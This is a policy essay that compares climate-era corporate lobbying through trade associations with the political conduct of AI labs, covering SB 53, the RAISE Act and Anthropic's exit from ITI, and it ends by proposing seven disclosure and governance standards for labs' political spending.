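Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year in dues to a trade association with a budget of $20 million, and the association spends $4 million fighting a climate bill. The company's share of that spending is $40,000. If the company also spends $500,000 lobbying for the bill, it looks like a strong supporter judged by its spending alone. But the association tells Congress that it speaks for the industry, and having the company's name on the membership list may be worth more to the association than the $40,000.

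A company can usually work out how much of its trade association dues paid for lobbying. American tax law doesn't let businesses deduct lobbying costs, so the association generally has to tell members the figure or pay a tax itself. Outsiders learn it only if a member publishes it.

The members who most dislike a bill tend to have the most influence over the association's position. If a bill would bring 98 members $20 million each and cost the other two $500 million each, the members as a group would gain $960 million. But if a hard internal campaign gives one company a 2% chance of changing the association's position, the attempt is worth $400,000 to a winner and $10 million to a loser. The losers will send senior people to the committee meetings and threaten to leave the association. The winners may well let the matter go, because the association is useful to them on taxes or trade. Associations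 that work by consensus are further biased against such bills, because a position that every member can accept is often to oppose the bill unless legislators weaken it.

Pooling also makes responsibility easy to deny. A member can tell critics that it is one company among many and disagrees with the group on this issue, while the group can say it represents no member in particular. Chamber of Progress, for example, states in its National Law Review profile that corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". That may keep the group from being a mouthpiece for its largest funder, but it also means that a partner cannot promise the public that its money won't pay for lobbying against the partner's own views.

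Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office has published a chapter on dark money from Senate Democrats' climate committee. The chapter treats trade associations and front groups as covert channels for fossil fuel companies. Whitehouse has long opposed those companies, and "covert" implies more planning than is necessary. A company can end up paying for opposition to climate policy because nobody in its government affairs office objected when its trade association took that position.

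### How often pledges and lobbying conflict

InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, grades both companies and associations from A+ to F. Its analysts collect public evidence such as consultation responses, executives' speeches and lobbying disclosures. They mark each item on a five-point scale from strong support for a climate policy to opposition, using the advice of UN scientific bodies as their benchmark. InfluenceMap then combines the resulting score for a company's own conduct with a score for the associations it belongs to, giving closer ties more weight. A company whose own statements support climate policy can therefore get a mediocre grade because of the groups it funds. InfluenceMap separately measures how active a company is, so that an opponent that lobbies little doesn't look as important as one that lobbies a lot.

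InfluenceMap's latest worldwide count of companies whose lobbying conflicts with their net-zero pledges, *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), covers almost 300 companies from the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest. It classed 58% of them, or about 170, as at risk of "net zero greenwash" because of their lobbying. InfluenceMap based its test on a UN expert group's guidance that companies with net-zero pledges should lobby for climate action and not against it, including through their trade associations.

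These grades cannot account for what lobbyists said in private. They also depend on the benchmark, so a company that opposes a climate law because it is badly written may lose marks. The 300 companies are probably not typical of business in general, since researchers have most reason to study large companies whose business depends on climate policy. A low grade is also not evidence that the company's lobbying changed any law.

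More recent figures for Europe are better. InfluenceMap's analysis of 200 of the largest European companies found that the share whose lobbying was "aligned" with climate goals rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the "misaligned" share fell from 34% to 14%, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*. The conflict is evidently not permanent, though this count and the earlier one use different samples and categories, so they aren't directly comparable.

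### What the associations spent

Federal lobbying reports show that companies and other groups spent over $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying expenditure. Fossil fuel companies, transport companies, utilities and their associations spent far more than environmental organisations and renewable energy companies. Spending seemed to rise when a major climate bill was before Congress and had some chance of passing.

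But lobbying reports leave out most advertising. *Following the money* (Brulle and Downie, 2022) used the tax filings of 89 trade associations active on climate issues to count $3.4 billion of political spending from 2008 to 2018. About $2.2 billion went to advertising and promotion, three times the $729 million spent on lobbying. Lobbying reports alone would have left out nearly four-fifths of the total.

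The filings record how much an association spent, but only loosely what it spent the money on. Some of the $2.2 billion will have paid for advertisements about jobs or petrol prices, or for campaigns unrelated to climate policy. The filings also don't show which members wanted the campaigns. Brulle and Downie establish that the associations had the means to drown out a member's own statements, but not that they changed the law.

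### What lobbying did to Waxman–Markey

The best attempt to measure lobbying's effect on climate law is by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019), who estimated how much lobbying reduced the Waxman–Markey bill's chances of becoming law. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

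The economists first needed to know which companies the bill would have helped. In 2009 and 2010 people could bet on its passage in a prediction market, and the market price gave a running estimate of the odds. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that the economists compared this price with companies' share prices. If a company's shares tended to rise when the bill looked more likely to pass, investors expected the company to gain from it, and if they tended to fall, investors expected it to lose. The economists then compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying, and used a model of lobbying as a contest to estimate what would have happened without lobbying.

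Rode and Meng estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They valued that 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that they thought the law would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

*Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports that companies expected to gain from the climate bill outspent those expected to lose, but that the expected losers lobbied more effectively. Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* describes the sums as comparable and names Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the losers. The economists told Carbon Brief that the losers might have been better at organising together, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but that their data could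 not show which explanation was right.

An effect of 13 points is large compared with the weak links that Ansolabehere and his colleagues found between PAC donations and votes in Congress. It is also harder to check, because Waxman–Markey had only one chance to pass. The 55% figure can't be tested against repeated outcomes, and it depends on the model of the contest. The estimate covers companies' own lobbying and doesn't isolate what their trade associations did, but it helps explain the associations' role, because trade associations are good at organising companies that stand to lose from a bill.

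### Apple and the US Chamber of Commerce

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed Waxman–Markey. In August 2009 one of its officials called for a public hearing on the evidence for climate change and compared the hearing to the Scopes trial, the 1925 court case about teaching evolution. Within weeks three electricity companies, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, said they would leave the Chamber. Nike resigned from its board but remained a member. On 5 October, Apple left the Chamber, effective immediately, writing that it was "frustrating to find the Chamber at odds with us" on greenhouse gases.

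Thomas Donohue, the Chamber's president, replied that Apple had not taken the time to understand the group's position. The Chamber kept opposing the bill, but the dispute led reporters to look at its membership, which weakened its claim to speak for American business. It had said it represented three million businesses, and it conceded that about 300,000 were direct members.

The departures did the companies little harm, and some had a commercial reason to go. Exelon owned the country's largest fleet of nuclear power stations, which a price on carbon would have made more valuable. In Meng and Rode's terms, it was an expected winner leaving a group that the losers had captured. Apple had much less to gain or lose from a carbon price, so its exit is better evidence that it acted on conviction. Apple's exit also left the Chamber with one fewer member to argue for climate laws from inside.

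A decade later the Chamber did change its language. In 2019 it said that inaction on climate was not an option, and in 2021 it accepted a market-based approach to cutting emissions. By then many more of its members had climate targets and a new president wanted climate legislation, so we can't attribute much of the change to the 2009 walkout.

### Technology companies and the 2021 climate bill

In 2021 Democrats put their main climate measures into a huge budget bill that also raised taxes on corporations. The Chamber promised to do everything it could to stop the bill, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also campaigned against it. That October the watchdog Accountable.US pointed out that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which had ambitious climate targets, belonged to groups that were fighting the bill. Apple had left the Chamber 12 years earlier, but its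 chief executive, Tim Cook, was a member of the Roundtable.

The bill combined climate measures with tax increases, so an association that defeated it over the taxes would have defeated the climate measures too. The Roundtable objected chiefly to the taxes, and the companies could fairly reply that supporting clean energy subsidies doesn't mean wanting to pay a higher tax rate. But a company that cared most about climate could have said publicly that it would accept the taxes to get the climate measures, instead of keeping quiet and letting the association make that choice for it.

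Congress passed a smaller version in August 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for energy and climate and a minimum tax on large companies' profits. Both associations opposed the law and failed to stop it, but their long fight may have helped shrink it. Nobody has separated their influence from that of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote Democrats needed.

### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

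ExxonMobil had said since 2009 that it supported a carbon tax, and in 2018 it promised $1 million to a campaign for one. In 2021 Unearthed, an investigative unit run by Greenpeace UK, secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist who thought he was talking to a recruitment consultant. McCoy said a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He also described letting trade associations answer hostile questions in Congress so that the company didn't have to.

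Darren Woods, the chief executive, said the comments did not represent the company's position and repeated its support for carbon pricing. McCoy apologised. The recording cannot prove what the board believed, because it is one employee's account, given to impress a possible employer, and Greenpeace chose what to publish.

A company that supports a law with no chance of passing gains a reputation for responsibility without giving up any profits. Meanwhile, its trade associations can oppose measures that might pass. Outsiders can look for this pattern without a secret recording. They can ask whether the company has ever supported a specific bill that would bind it, at a time when the bill could pass, and whether it put as much effort into that bill as its associations put into stopping others.

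### Whether leaving changed the associations

Some oil companies responded to pressure from investors by reviewing their trade group memberships. Each company compared the associations' climate positions with its own, then stayed, stayed and objected, or left. Shell's first review, in 2019, covered 19 associations and led it to leave American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), which represents refineries. Total, now TotalEnergies, left AFPM later that year. In early 2020, BP left AFPM and two regional associations in the western states.

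After losing three of the world's largest oil companies, AFPM kept the positions they had objected to. In 2024 it ran a seven-figure advertising campaign against federal vehicle emission rules, which it described as a ban on petrol cars. This fits the earlier argument about opposed members. When members who favour a policy leave, the remaining members are more opposed to it on average, and the association has less reason to compromise.

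The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby, is a more hopeful case. TotalEnergies left it in January 2021, citing API's support for looser rules on methane, a potent greenhouse gas, among other reasons. Two months later, API endorsed a price on carbon for the first time. TotalEnergies's departure may have contributed, as may pressure from BP and Shell, which had stayed and said they would argue for change from inside. The election of Joe Biden may also have contributed, since he had taken office that January and was likely to regulate if Congress did not. Like ExxonMobil, however, API supported a carbon price that was a distant prospect, and it then opposed a fee on methane emissions that Congress was considering.

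Judging from these cases, reviewing or leaving a trade association seems to do more to make a company's own position consistent than to change the association's. That still has some value, because the company stops paying for the lobbying and legislators learn that the industry is divided.

### Climate pledges since 2025

Political support for climate policy weakened sharply in the United States in 2025. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* reports that corporate net-zero pledges still rose that year. Research from the London School of Economics (LSE) on more than 550 companies found that 30% had long-term targets in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, up from 9% in 2020.

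Near-term commitments were weaker. About three-quarters of the companies in the LSE research failed to meet the Paris Agreement's goals when judged on their short- and medium-term targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) found that the world's 30 largest food and agriculture companies were dropping or delaying short-term targets, although the number of targets overall was stable. In February 2025, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy and raised its spending on oil and gas. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, through which banks had made joint climate commitments, closed that October after many of its largest members left.

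Executives whose companies set targets for 2050 will have retired by then. Lobbying concerns the laws of the next year or two, so it is more like the short-term targets that companies were abandoning. Membership reviews are also voluntary, and a company that has given up a target no longer has to explain why its association opposes that target. This decline was not universal, as the European figures show that lobbying there had moved closer to climate goals by 2025.

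### Which labs belong to which groups

The AI industry has inherited trade associations that older technology companies built. TechNet lobbies in Washington and all 50 states for technology companies. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) works mainly on federal and international policy, and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other businesses.

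| Association | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Joined | Joined | Executive sits on its council |
| ITI | Left in September 2026 | Member | Member |
| BSA, August 2025 | Not a member | Member | Not a member |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member | Member | Member |

TechNet announced Anthropic and the payments company Block as new members, and welcomed OpenAI in a separate statement. These announcements don't show whether the companies are still members. TechNet also lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, on its executive council, which gives Google a more senior position than an ordinary member. The Frontier Model Forum is a different kind of group. Its *Membership* page describes it as a non-profit for advancing the safe development of frontier AI, and lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as members alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

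Chamber of Progress's backers have included Google, Amazon and Meta. The US Chamber of Commerce doesn't publish a full list of members, so the public can't tell whether a particular lab pays it dues unless the lab discloses it.

Membership can buy a good deal of influence. TechNet says in *Benefits of Membership* that it worked on 808 state bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed on 87% of them, or roughly 700. Like a super PAC's win rate, this figure is weak evidence of influence, because most bills in most legislatures fail, and an association that opposes many of them will often be on the winning side whatever it does. TechNet also runs PACs that support state and federal candidates and holds fundraising events for them. A lab that stays out of elections could still belong to a group that takes part in them, even though the lab's dues can't go to federal candidates.

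### SB 53

California's SB 53 is the clearest test because the labs and their associations took written positions on the same bill. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and gives some protection to staff who report dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter and Chamber of Progress as an opponent. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

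Its analysis quotes Anthropic's letter and a joint letter from TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber, and the two disagree on several parts of the bill.

| Part of the bill | Anthropic | TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for companies below $500 million in revenue | Welcomed them, to spare small companies needless burdens | Wanted the bill to cover risky models whatever the developer's size |
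| Confidential reports to the state on models used inside a company | Listed them among the bill's merits | Called quarterly reports unnecessary and feared leaks |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Supported it | Thought existing law was enough |
| Companies' published safety plans | Wanted a legal duty to do what leading labs already did | Wanted companies free to leave out sensitive information without justifying each redaction |

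If Anthropic was still paying dues to TechNet that September, it was helping to fund opposition to a bill it publicly supported. The associations had a reasonable argument, as the governor's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small company can build a dangerous model. But extending the bill to small companies would have given those companies a reason to oppose it.

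The opponents had already won major concessions. The committee reports that, to address their concerns, the bill's author dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter the Business Software Alliance (BSA) sent on 21 August, had argued that the audits were premature because auditors had no agreed standards for AI. The amended text came out on 5 September. The timing is consistent with the BSA having some influence, but it was one of many opponents, and the revenue exemption was partly Anthropic's idea.

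OpenAI was a member of the BSA, and its position in 2025 was close to the group's. OpenAI (2025) made the industry's usual case against a patchwork of state rules. The day before, its head of global affairs had signed a letter to the governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking California to accept compliance with other safety frameworks in place of the state's own rules. The final bill granted a small part of this by letting a state agency recognise federal rules that are at least as strict.

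A climate-style review, which compares a company's positions with those of its associations, would have found little wrong with OpenAI here, because the company and the association agreed. Both were in tension with OpenAI's stated mission, but a review of memberships isn't designed to detect that.

A year later, OpenAI changed its position. After the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the hack. If the BSA still holds its 2025 view, OpenAI now has the same kind of conflict with the BSA that Anthropic had with TechNet.

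### New York and preemption

Trade groups fought New York's RAISE Act harder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where SB 53 generally allows 15 days. In May, Chamber of Progress (2025), the BSA, CCIA and others had written to oppose the bill, arguing that legislators should target particular misuses of AI instead of regulating the underlying models. CCIA (2025) then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it because it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Hedger (2025), the policy director of the trade group NetChoice, also objected on constitutional grounds that making companies describe how they reduce risk would compel them to speak.

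Anthropic was less enthusiastic about RAISE than about SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position and worried about the effect on smaller companies, so Anthropic's silence can't be blamed on a trade association. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders expected Hochul to sign the bill but feared that industry pressure would weaken it. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law once supporting it was safe.

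Anthropic disagreed more plainly with its trade associations on preemption. Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework aims to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws, and the accompanying SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes TechNet, ITI, NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. OpenAI has long wanted national standards, so the associations' general aim suits it better, even though it did not endorse Cruz's framework.

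The associations also held this position before the current disputes. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto of SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, arguing that its requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Two years later, Congress still had not passed a general AI safety law.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

In September 2026 Anthropic left the trade group ITI, as Apple had left a trade group in 2009. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic left after ITI asked Congress to remove three bills on chip exports, all of which Anthropic supported, from the annual defence bill. One would give Congress time to review some export licences, another would require companies to track their AI chips, and the third would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

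ITI told Axios that the letter reflected the "broad consensus position" of its members, who include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Nvidia had an unusually strong interest in the result because it sells the chips. OpenAI may have agreed with the letter, or it may have had no strong view and let the association speak for it. Both would fit ITI's description, which lets a member avoid stating its own view.

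Anthropic gave up an ally when it left ITI. In March, ITI had joined TechNet, CCIA and another association in a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which TechNet (2026) announced. A lab in a dispute with its own government has reason to value such support, so leaving six months later suggests that the export bills mattered to the company. ITI kept its position, as the Chamber had when Apple left.

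It is harder to explain why Anthropic left one association over chips but stayed in TechNet, which had opposed SB 53, a bill much closer to Anthropic's safety mission. TechNet's opposition was conditional, and Anthropic may have thought it could soften that opposition as a member. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the rule it uses to decide when to leave an association.

### How far the comparison holds

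Companies with climate pledges are an imperfect comparison for AI labs. Apple and Microsoft make phones and software, and their emissions are a by-product. A frontier lab is closer to ExxonMobil because it sells the technology it says is dangerous. Almost any serious AI safety law will affect its main product, so if its trade association opposes one, the lab can't say, as Apple might about a tax bill, that the conflict arose from an unrelated part of the association's work.

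The labs have also asked for laws that would bind them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the state senate had already approved a version by 37 votes to none. Unlike ExxonMobil with its carbon tax, Anthropic was supporting a real bill that could pass and would apply to it, though complying would cost it little. OpenAI asked more recently for the law to be strengthened, when the company needed to restore its reputation.

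A lab can also lobby against its mission without a trade group. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. Some safety advocates, who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, were "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that the episode had put Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded lab, on the defensive. A review of Anthropic's trade group memberships would have missed this direct lobbying.

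The advocates and Anthropic also disagreed about what a good law would look like, and no body of experts has settled that question for AI. In climate policy, UN scientists have broadly settled how fast emissions must fall, so InfluenceMap can mark a company down for opposing a policy that benchmark supports. Anyone grading an AI lab would first have to choose a benchmark, and a grader who favoured strict liability would give very different marks from one who favoured transparency.

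Trade association dues are probably a small part of the money that links labs to politics, much of which came from individuals such as the Brockmans. A grading system that looked only at companies and their associations would have given OpenAI the same marks whether or not its president had paid for a super PAC. The climate researchers were right to study trade associations for oil companies, which had spent decades building them to speak on their behalf. The newer AI companies entered politics when a few rich employees could pay for a campaign themselves.

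## Standards for judging a lab's political conduct

Nobody has written a code of political conduct for AI labs, but several codes exist for other companies. They cover much of what went wrong in 2026, though they include less guidance on executives who give their own money.

### What existing codes ask for

The most detailed American code comes from the Center for Political Accountability (CPA), a non-profit, and the Zicklin Center, which studies business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They released it in 2020 as a model code and now call it a framework. The *CPA-Zicklin Framework for Corporate Political Spending* (2026) calls for a company to disclose its political contributions and any trade association dues that pay for political spending. The company's board must require outside groups to report how they used its money and which candidates they promoted. Every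 year, senior management and the board should also consider whether the recipients' positions conflict with the company's values.

Two of the framework's 12 provisions suit a safety lab badly. One requires political spending to reflect "the company's interests, as an entity", which should stop executives from spending company money on their own politics. Read literally, it would also forbid a gift that served a lab's mission at the expense of its profits. The other gives preference to gifts made directly to candidates, presumably because outsiders can trace them. Companies can't legally make such gifts in federal races, and where state law allows them, they tie a company to a politician more closely than any other kind of gift.

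Only four companies in the S&P 500 have committed to the framework or said their principles match it: Clorox, Nucor, Sempra and FirstEnergy. In 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, agreed to pay a $230 million penalty over a scheme to bribe the speaker of the state's House with money it had passed through a 501(c)(4) group.

The Center for Political Accountability also grades companies that have not requested it. Its *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) scores 494 companies from the S&P 500, using only what they publish on their websites. Just over half of the 70 points are for disclosure, and the rest are for written policies and oversight. A company that bans a type of spending gets full marks for disclosing it. Alphabet and Meta each scored 97.1%, and lost points only because no board committee approves their political spending.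 Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies and had no score.

The index does not measure how much a company spends or what the money is for. Meta launched its own super PACs in late summer 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and that November it still had one of the highest scores in the country.

*Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, first addresses whether a company should get involved in an issue at all. Under these principles, a company has an "authentic basis" for taking part if it helped to cause the problem, if the issue affects its business or its commitments, or if the issue threatens systems that society depends on and the company can help. An AI lab meets all three conditions when Congress debates AI law, so this test would hardly restrain it in that debate. The lab would find it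 harder to justify a gift to a party's general funds.

A company that does take part should keep its own political activity and that of its trade associations in line with its stated purpose, argue from evidence, and report what it does. Companies that support these principles begin by adopting the CPA's code, the GRI 415 reporting standard, or a ban on using company money in elections. Roll Call's *IBM, Pirelli Tire among companies signing political money principles* (2023) lists IBM, Danone North America and the Aspen Skiing Company among the first to sign up.

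Investors including BNP Paribas Asset Management, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and the Church of England Pensions Board wrote the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, released in March 2022, according to ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying*. Its 14 points commit a company to lobby in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, to disclose its support for trade groups, and to act when those groups take a conflicting position. One supporter, quoted in edie's *$130trn investor coalition commits to end support for corporates that block climate*, said that companies otherwise end up "financing both sides of the issue". The 1.5°C goal lets investors judge a company's lobbying against a target the company did not choose. Reuters' *Investors launch global standard for corporate climate lobbying* (2022) reports that the investors also warned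 of a sanction for laggards, who could face a shareholder vote.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, first issued lobbying standards in 2010. The revised version, *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (May 2024), asks governments to make companies disclose where their lobbying money comes from, which organisations they belong to and which they pay to lobby. Directors and senior executives would also have to disclose their own ties to outside groups when those ties are closely linked to lobbying. That goes further than the CPA's framework, but the recommendation exempts people acting "in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others". OpenAI has always described Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future as personal. A strict regulator might answer that the exemption doesn't apply, because he gave to a network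 he was building with other donors. The question is theoretical for now, since the OECD only encourages companies to follow the recommendation.

### Do codes change behaviour?

Companies disclose more than they used to. The average score in the CPA's index rose from 39.8% in 2015 to 60.4% in 2025, and the number of companies scoring below 20% fell from 204 to 88.

Pressure from shareholders probably explains part of the rise. Companies that reached a disclosure agreement with shareholders average 79.0%, those that faced a shareholder resolution but made no agreement average 65.1%, and those that never faced one average 47.1%. The companies in the last group are much smaller, and small companies tend to score badly. But the first two groups have almost the same average market value, so size can't explain the 14 points between them. The companies that agreed to disclose may have been the ones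 that objected least to disclosure. Dollar Tree went from 2.9% to 82.9% in a year after the activist shareholder John Chevedden took up the issue there, yet Workday gained 74 points without any recorded pressure from the CPA's partners. Companies also break these agreements. Five, including MGM Resorts and Match Group, had disclosed none of their 2024 political spending when the index came out.

There is much less evidence that codes affect what companies spend or whom they support. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* puts federal corporate political spending in the midterms at a record $646 million, after a decade of rising disclosure scores. A December 2025 newsletter from the Center for Political Accountability reported a study that found a correlation between companies' openness and how well their political spending matched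 their values. The causation could run either way, because companies whose spending matches their values have less to hide. Research described in Walton College's *Shining a Light on Corporate Political Spending* found a stronger link between lobbying and financial performance at companies that were open about their political activity. That gives shareholders a good reason to want disclosure, but it may be less reassuring to people who think companies already have too much influence.

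The climate standard has had some shareholder support. By its launch, a shareholder proposal on climate lobbying drafted by BNP Paribas had won six majority votes in two years, according to the investors' announcement, *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying*. The lobbying of large European companies moved closer to climate goals between 2019 and 2025, but European climate law also changed a great deal in that period.

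Shareholders have since lost some of their leverage in the United States. Before the 2026 season of annual meetings, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped advising companies on whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. Six companies then excluded political disclosure proposals on their own authority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*. The shareholder behind one of the proposals sued, and the company settled by agreeing to adopt part of it.

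Governments have been slow to adopt the OECD's standards for regulating lobbying. The *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* found that OECD members meet 43% of these criteria, slightly less than in 2022. More members now keep a public register of lobbyists, but only 12 of the 29 countries in the study with a working register make lobbyists name the law they are trying to influence.

### Abstention at IBM

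IBM has long refused to give money to candidates or parties and has no corporate PAC. The Center for Political Accountability lists it among 23 S&P 500 companies that bar any use of company money to influence elections and ask the groups they fund to respect the ban. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and RTX are on the same list, but each runs a large employee-funded PAC, so IBM's abstention is stricter. Pirelli, the tyre maker, combines "a global ban on political campaign contributions" with a policy on ethical lobbying, according to one of its executives in the Erb Institute's *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2024).

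IBM is nonetheless active in politics. It spends millions of dollars a year on lobbying and belongs to trade associations that also lobby. In 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and proposed changes to policing law. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy and trust officer, testified at the same Senate hearing on AI as OpenAI's Sam Altman. She urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

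IBM's example shows that a company can refuse to fund elections and still be heard by officials. It doesn't show that abstaining has no downside, because nobody knows what IBM might have gained by giving. IBM is also a century-old government supplier with employees in many states, so officials may be more willing to listen to it than to a young lab in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

A lab that abstained from election spending could still do everything IBM does. It could testify, publish its safety tests, endorse laws by name, draft model legislation and give every serious candidate the same briefing. It could even pay for advertisements about its discoveries, provided they didn't mention candidates or ballot measures.

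If a super PAC attacked a legislator for supporting a safety law, a lab that abstained from election spending could correct a false claim about the law, but other people would have to pay for the legislator's defence. This is the main drawback of abstaining, and how serious it is depends on whether other donors come forward, as many did for Alex Bores in New York.

A lab's abstention would have to cover more than donations to candidates. Anthropic would need to close AnthroPAC and stop giving to 501(c)(4) groups that do election work, since even a gift restricted to other purposes can free up money for that work. OpenAI would have to stay out of ballot measures. The most senior executives at both companies would also have to promise to abstain.

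### Seven proposed standards

A lab that decides to spend money on elections needs rules. The seven standards below are a proposal that draws on parts of existing codes and on the disputes of 2026. No lab has adopted them as a set. Each standard has a test that an outsider could apply. The sums of money and the deadlines are judgement calls.

| Standard | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Full and prompt disclosure | Within two days of a gift, the lab publishes the amount, the recipient and the exact wording of any restriction |
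| One account | A single public page lists political gifts by the company, its PAC, its directors and its senior executives, along with its trade association dues |
| Positions that the money must match | The lab publishes specific positions, and explains any gift to a person or group that opposes them |
| Board approval and a staff voice | Independent directors approve each large gift, and the lab publishes the result of an advisory staff ballot |
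| No hidden donors | Every group the lab funds names all donors of $10,000 or more |
| A reason why lobbying would not suffice | Before giving, the lab publishes what it wants to achieve and which milder methods it has tried |
| A condition for stopping | The lab names a date, a total or an event after which it will stop, and outsiders can tell when that point has come |

Publishing the terms of Anthropic's first gift immediately would have prevented the confusion over it. Two days is a reasonable deadline for disclosing such terms, since super PACs already report large independent spending that fast. People who support political spending by labs may object that early disclosure helps their opponents prepare. People who think labs should abstain will say that disclosure lets people see who is buying influence but doesn't stop them from buying it.

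A lab should give a single account of its political activity, including gifts from the people who run it and any advice they give to political groups, such as Chris Lehane's help in setting up Leading the Future. The account should also cover gifts that please politicians but don't fund elections. For example, Campaign Legal Center describes AI companies joining a rush to give millions of dollars around President Trump's 2025 inauguration. Some companies already meet this standard for trade associations. Visa lists the American associations to which it pays at least $25,000 a year, and the California utility PG&E publishes the part of its dues that went to lobbying or elections.

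Executives may object that their private politics are no one else's business. Their gifts to super PACs and candidates are already public, so the lab would only be collecting those records in one place. Their gifts to 501(c)(4) groups are not public, so the lab would have to ask them to disclose those gifts voluntarily or check whether California's protections for employees' political activity allow it to require disclosure. The lab should leave out ordinary engineers because they don't decide what it does. An abstainer may worry instead that a tidy account of executives' political giving could make it look like a normal part of running a lab.

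**Positions.** A lab's policy positions have to be specific enough that a candidate who receives its money could fail to meet them. Anthropic's July announcement points to a policy framework under which governments could check companies' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of a dangerous model. An outsider could compare a candidate's record with those proposals. OpenAI's June statement supports "thoughtful regulation", which few candidates would openly oppose. AI policy has no agreed goal like the 1.5°C target in climate policy, so a lab can still choose positions that are easy to meet, but the public could see that it had done so.

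Under this standard, candidates who want a lab's money can learn what to say from its published list, which deepens the dependence that critics of political money complain about. Defenders of spending will add that the better of two candidates sometimes disagrees with half the list. The lab can still support that candidate if it explains the exception.

**Approval.** Only about one in eight S&P 500 companies has a board committee that approves political spending. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the natural choice for this role. OpenAI would need directors who had no part in the network or campaign concerned. A staff ballot would not bind the directors, but it would bring out objections before the money is spent. At OpenAI, objections came months later. Managers may fear that every gift would start an internal election campaign. A ballot also won't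 satisfy someone who objects to corporate spending because nobody authorised it, since a majority of the staff can't consent for the rest.

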